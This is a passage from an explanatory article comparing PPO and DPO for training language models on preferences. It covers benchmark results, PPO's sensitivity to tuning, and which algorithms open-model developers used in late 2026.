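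Changing the data mattered far more than changing the algorithm. With DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A team with a fixed budget would therefore gain more by improving its preference data than by replacing DPO with PPO.

The same study shows that PPO's advantage isn't dependable. With Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, and PPO averaged 64.9 or 65.8 depending on the reward model. (The paper's text describes DPO as ahead here, contrary to its results.) When the researchers added more mathematics and code to the mix of training prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

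### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well each team tuned PPO. Xu and colleagues measured this on introductory APPS problems by adding one change at a time to a standard implementation:

| Version of PPO | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT model, for comparison | 38.6% |
| Standard PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| With advantages rescaled to a standard size | 38.1% |
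| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4% |

A researcher who stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO makes a model much worse, but after the changes in the last row would have concluded that it beats the alternatives. On the dialogue data, the same changes raised the evaluation score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so tuning may not explain every conflicting result on that data.

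PPO's need for tuning is an argument for simpler methods. If PPO beats DPO by one point after weeks of tuning but loses by 20 without it, a small team may reasonably choose DPO. A laboratory that trains many models can spread that work across them.

These comparisons are dated because they used models of at most 34 billion parameters that are far behind current ones. They mostly relied on GPT-4 or other models as judges. There is little newer evidence under learned rewards. The large 2026 comparison by Wei and colleagues used checkable tasks and compared PPO with a group baseline, not DPO. Lambert concluded in November 2026 that studies with controlled data put DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, and that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO's variants. He co-authored the study by Ivison and colleagues, so his view isn't independent of it.

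### What developers use in late 2026

Liu, Shi and Sun still describe PPO as one of the most widely adopted algorithms for RLHF. The open recipes that Lambert surveys suggest a more mixed picture:

- Tülu 3 trained on about a million preference pairs with DPO, then used PPO on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. It started the value model from a reward model, as InstructGPT had.
- Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 also used preference pairs with methods of the DPO type.
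- DeepSeek used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models. R1's last stage combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences, so GRPO has taken over PPO's original job there as well.
- ByteDance's work on competition mathematics is among the clearest documented uses of PPO since 2025, and its rewards came from checking answers.

Of the recipes that Lambert treats as landmarks, only the oldest, InstructGPT, centers on RLHF. The developers of several recent open models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, first train specialist models with SFT and a lot of reinforcement learning. They then train one final model to imitate the specialists on answers that the final model writes itself. There may be no single answer to which algorithm trained such a model.

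Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on preferences labelled by a model, because it is simple and performs well. He expects developers to return to training on preferences with reinforcement learning, since they have already built the systems for training on checkable problems. If they do, those systems would run GRPO or RLOO as easily as PPO.

The companies with the strongest models don't publish enough to show whether PPO is needed. OpenAI and Anthropic both described using PPO for their assistants in 2022, but OpenAI did not name the algorithm in its account of the GPT-4o update in 2025. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex recent models have not released full details of their training, so it is not publicly known whether ChatGPT or Claude is still trained on people's preferences using PPO.
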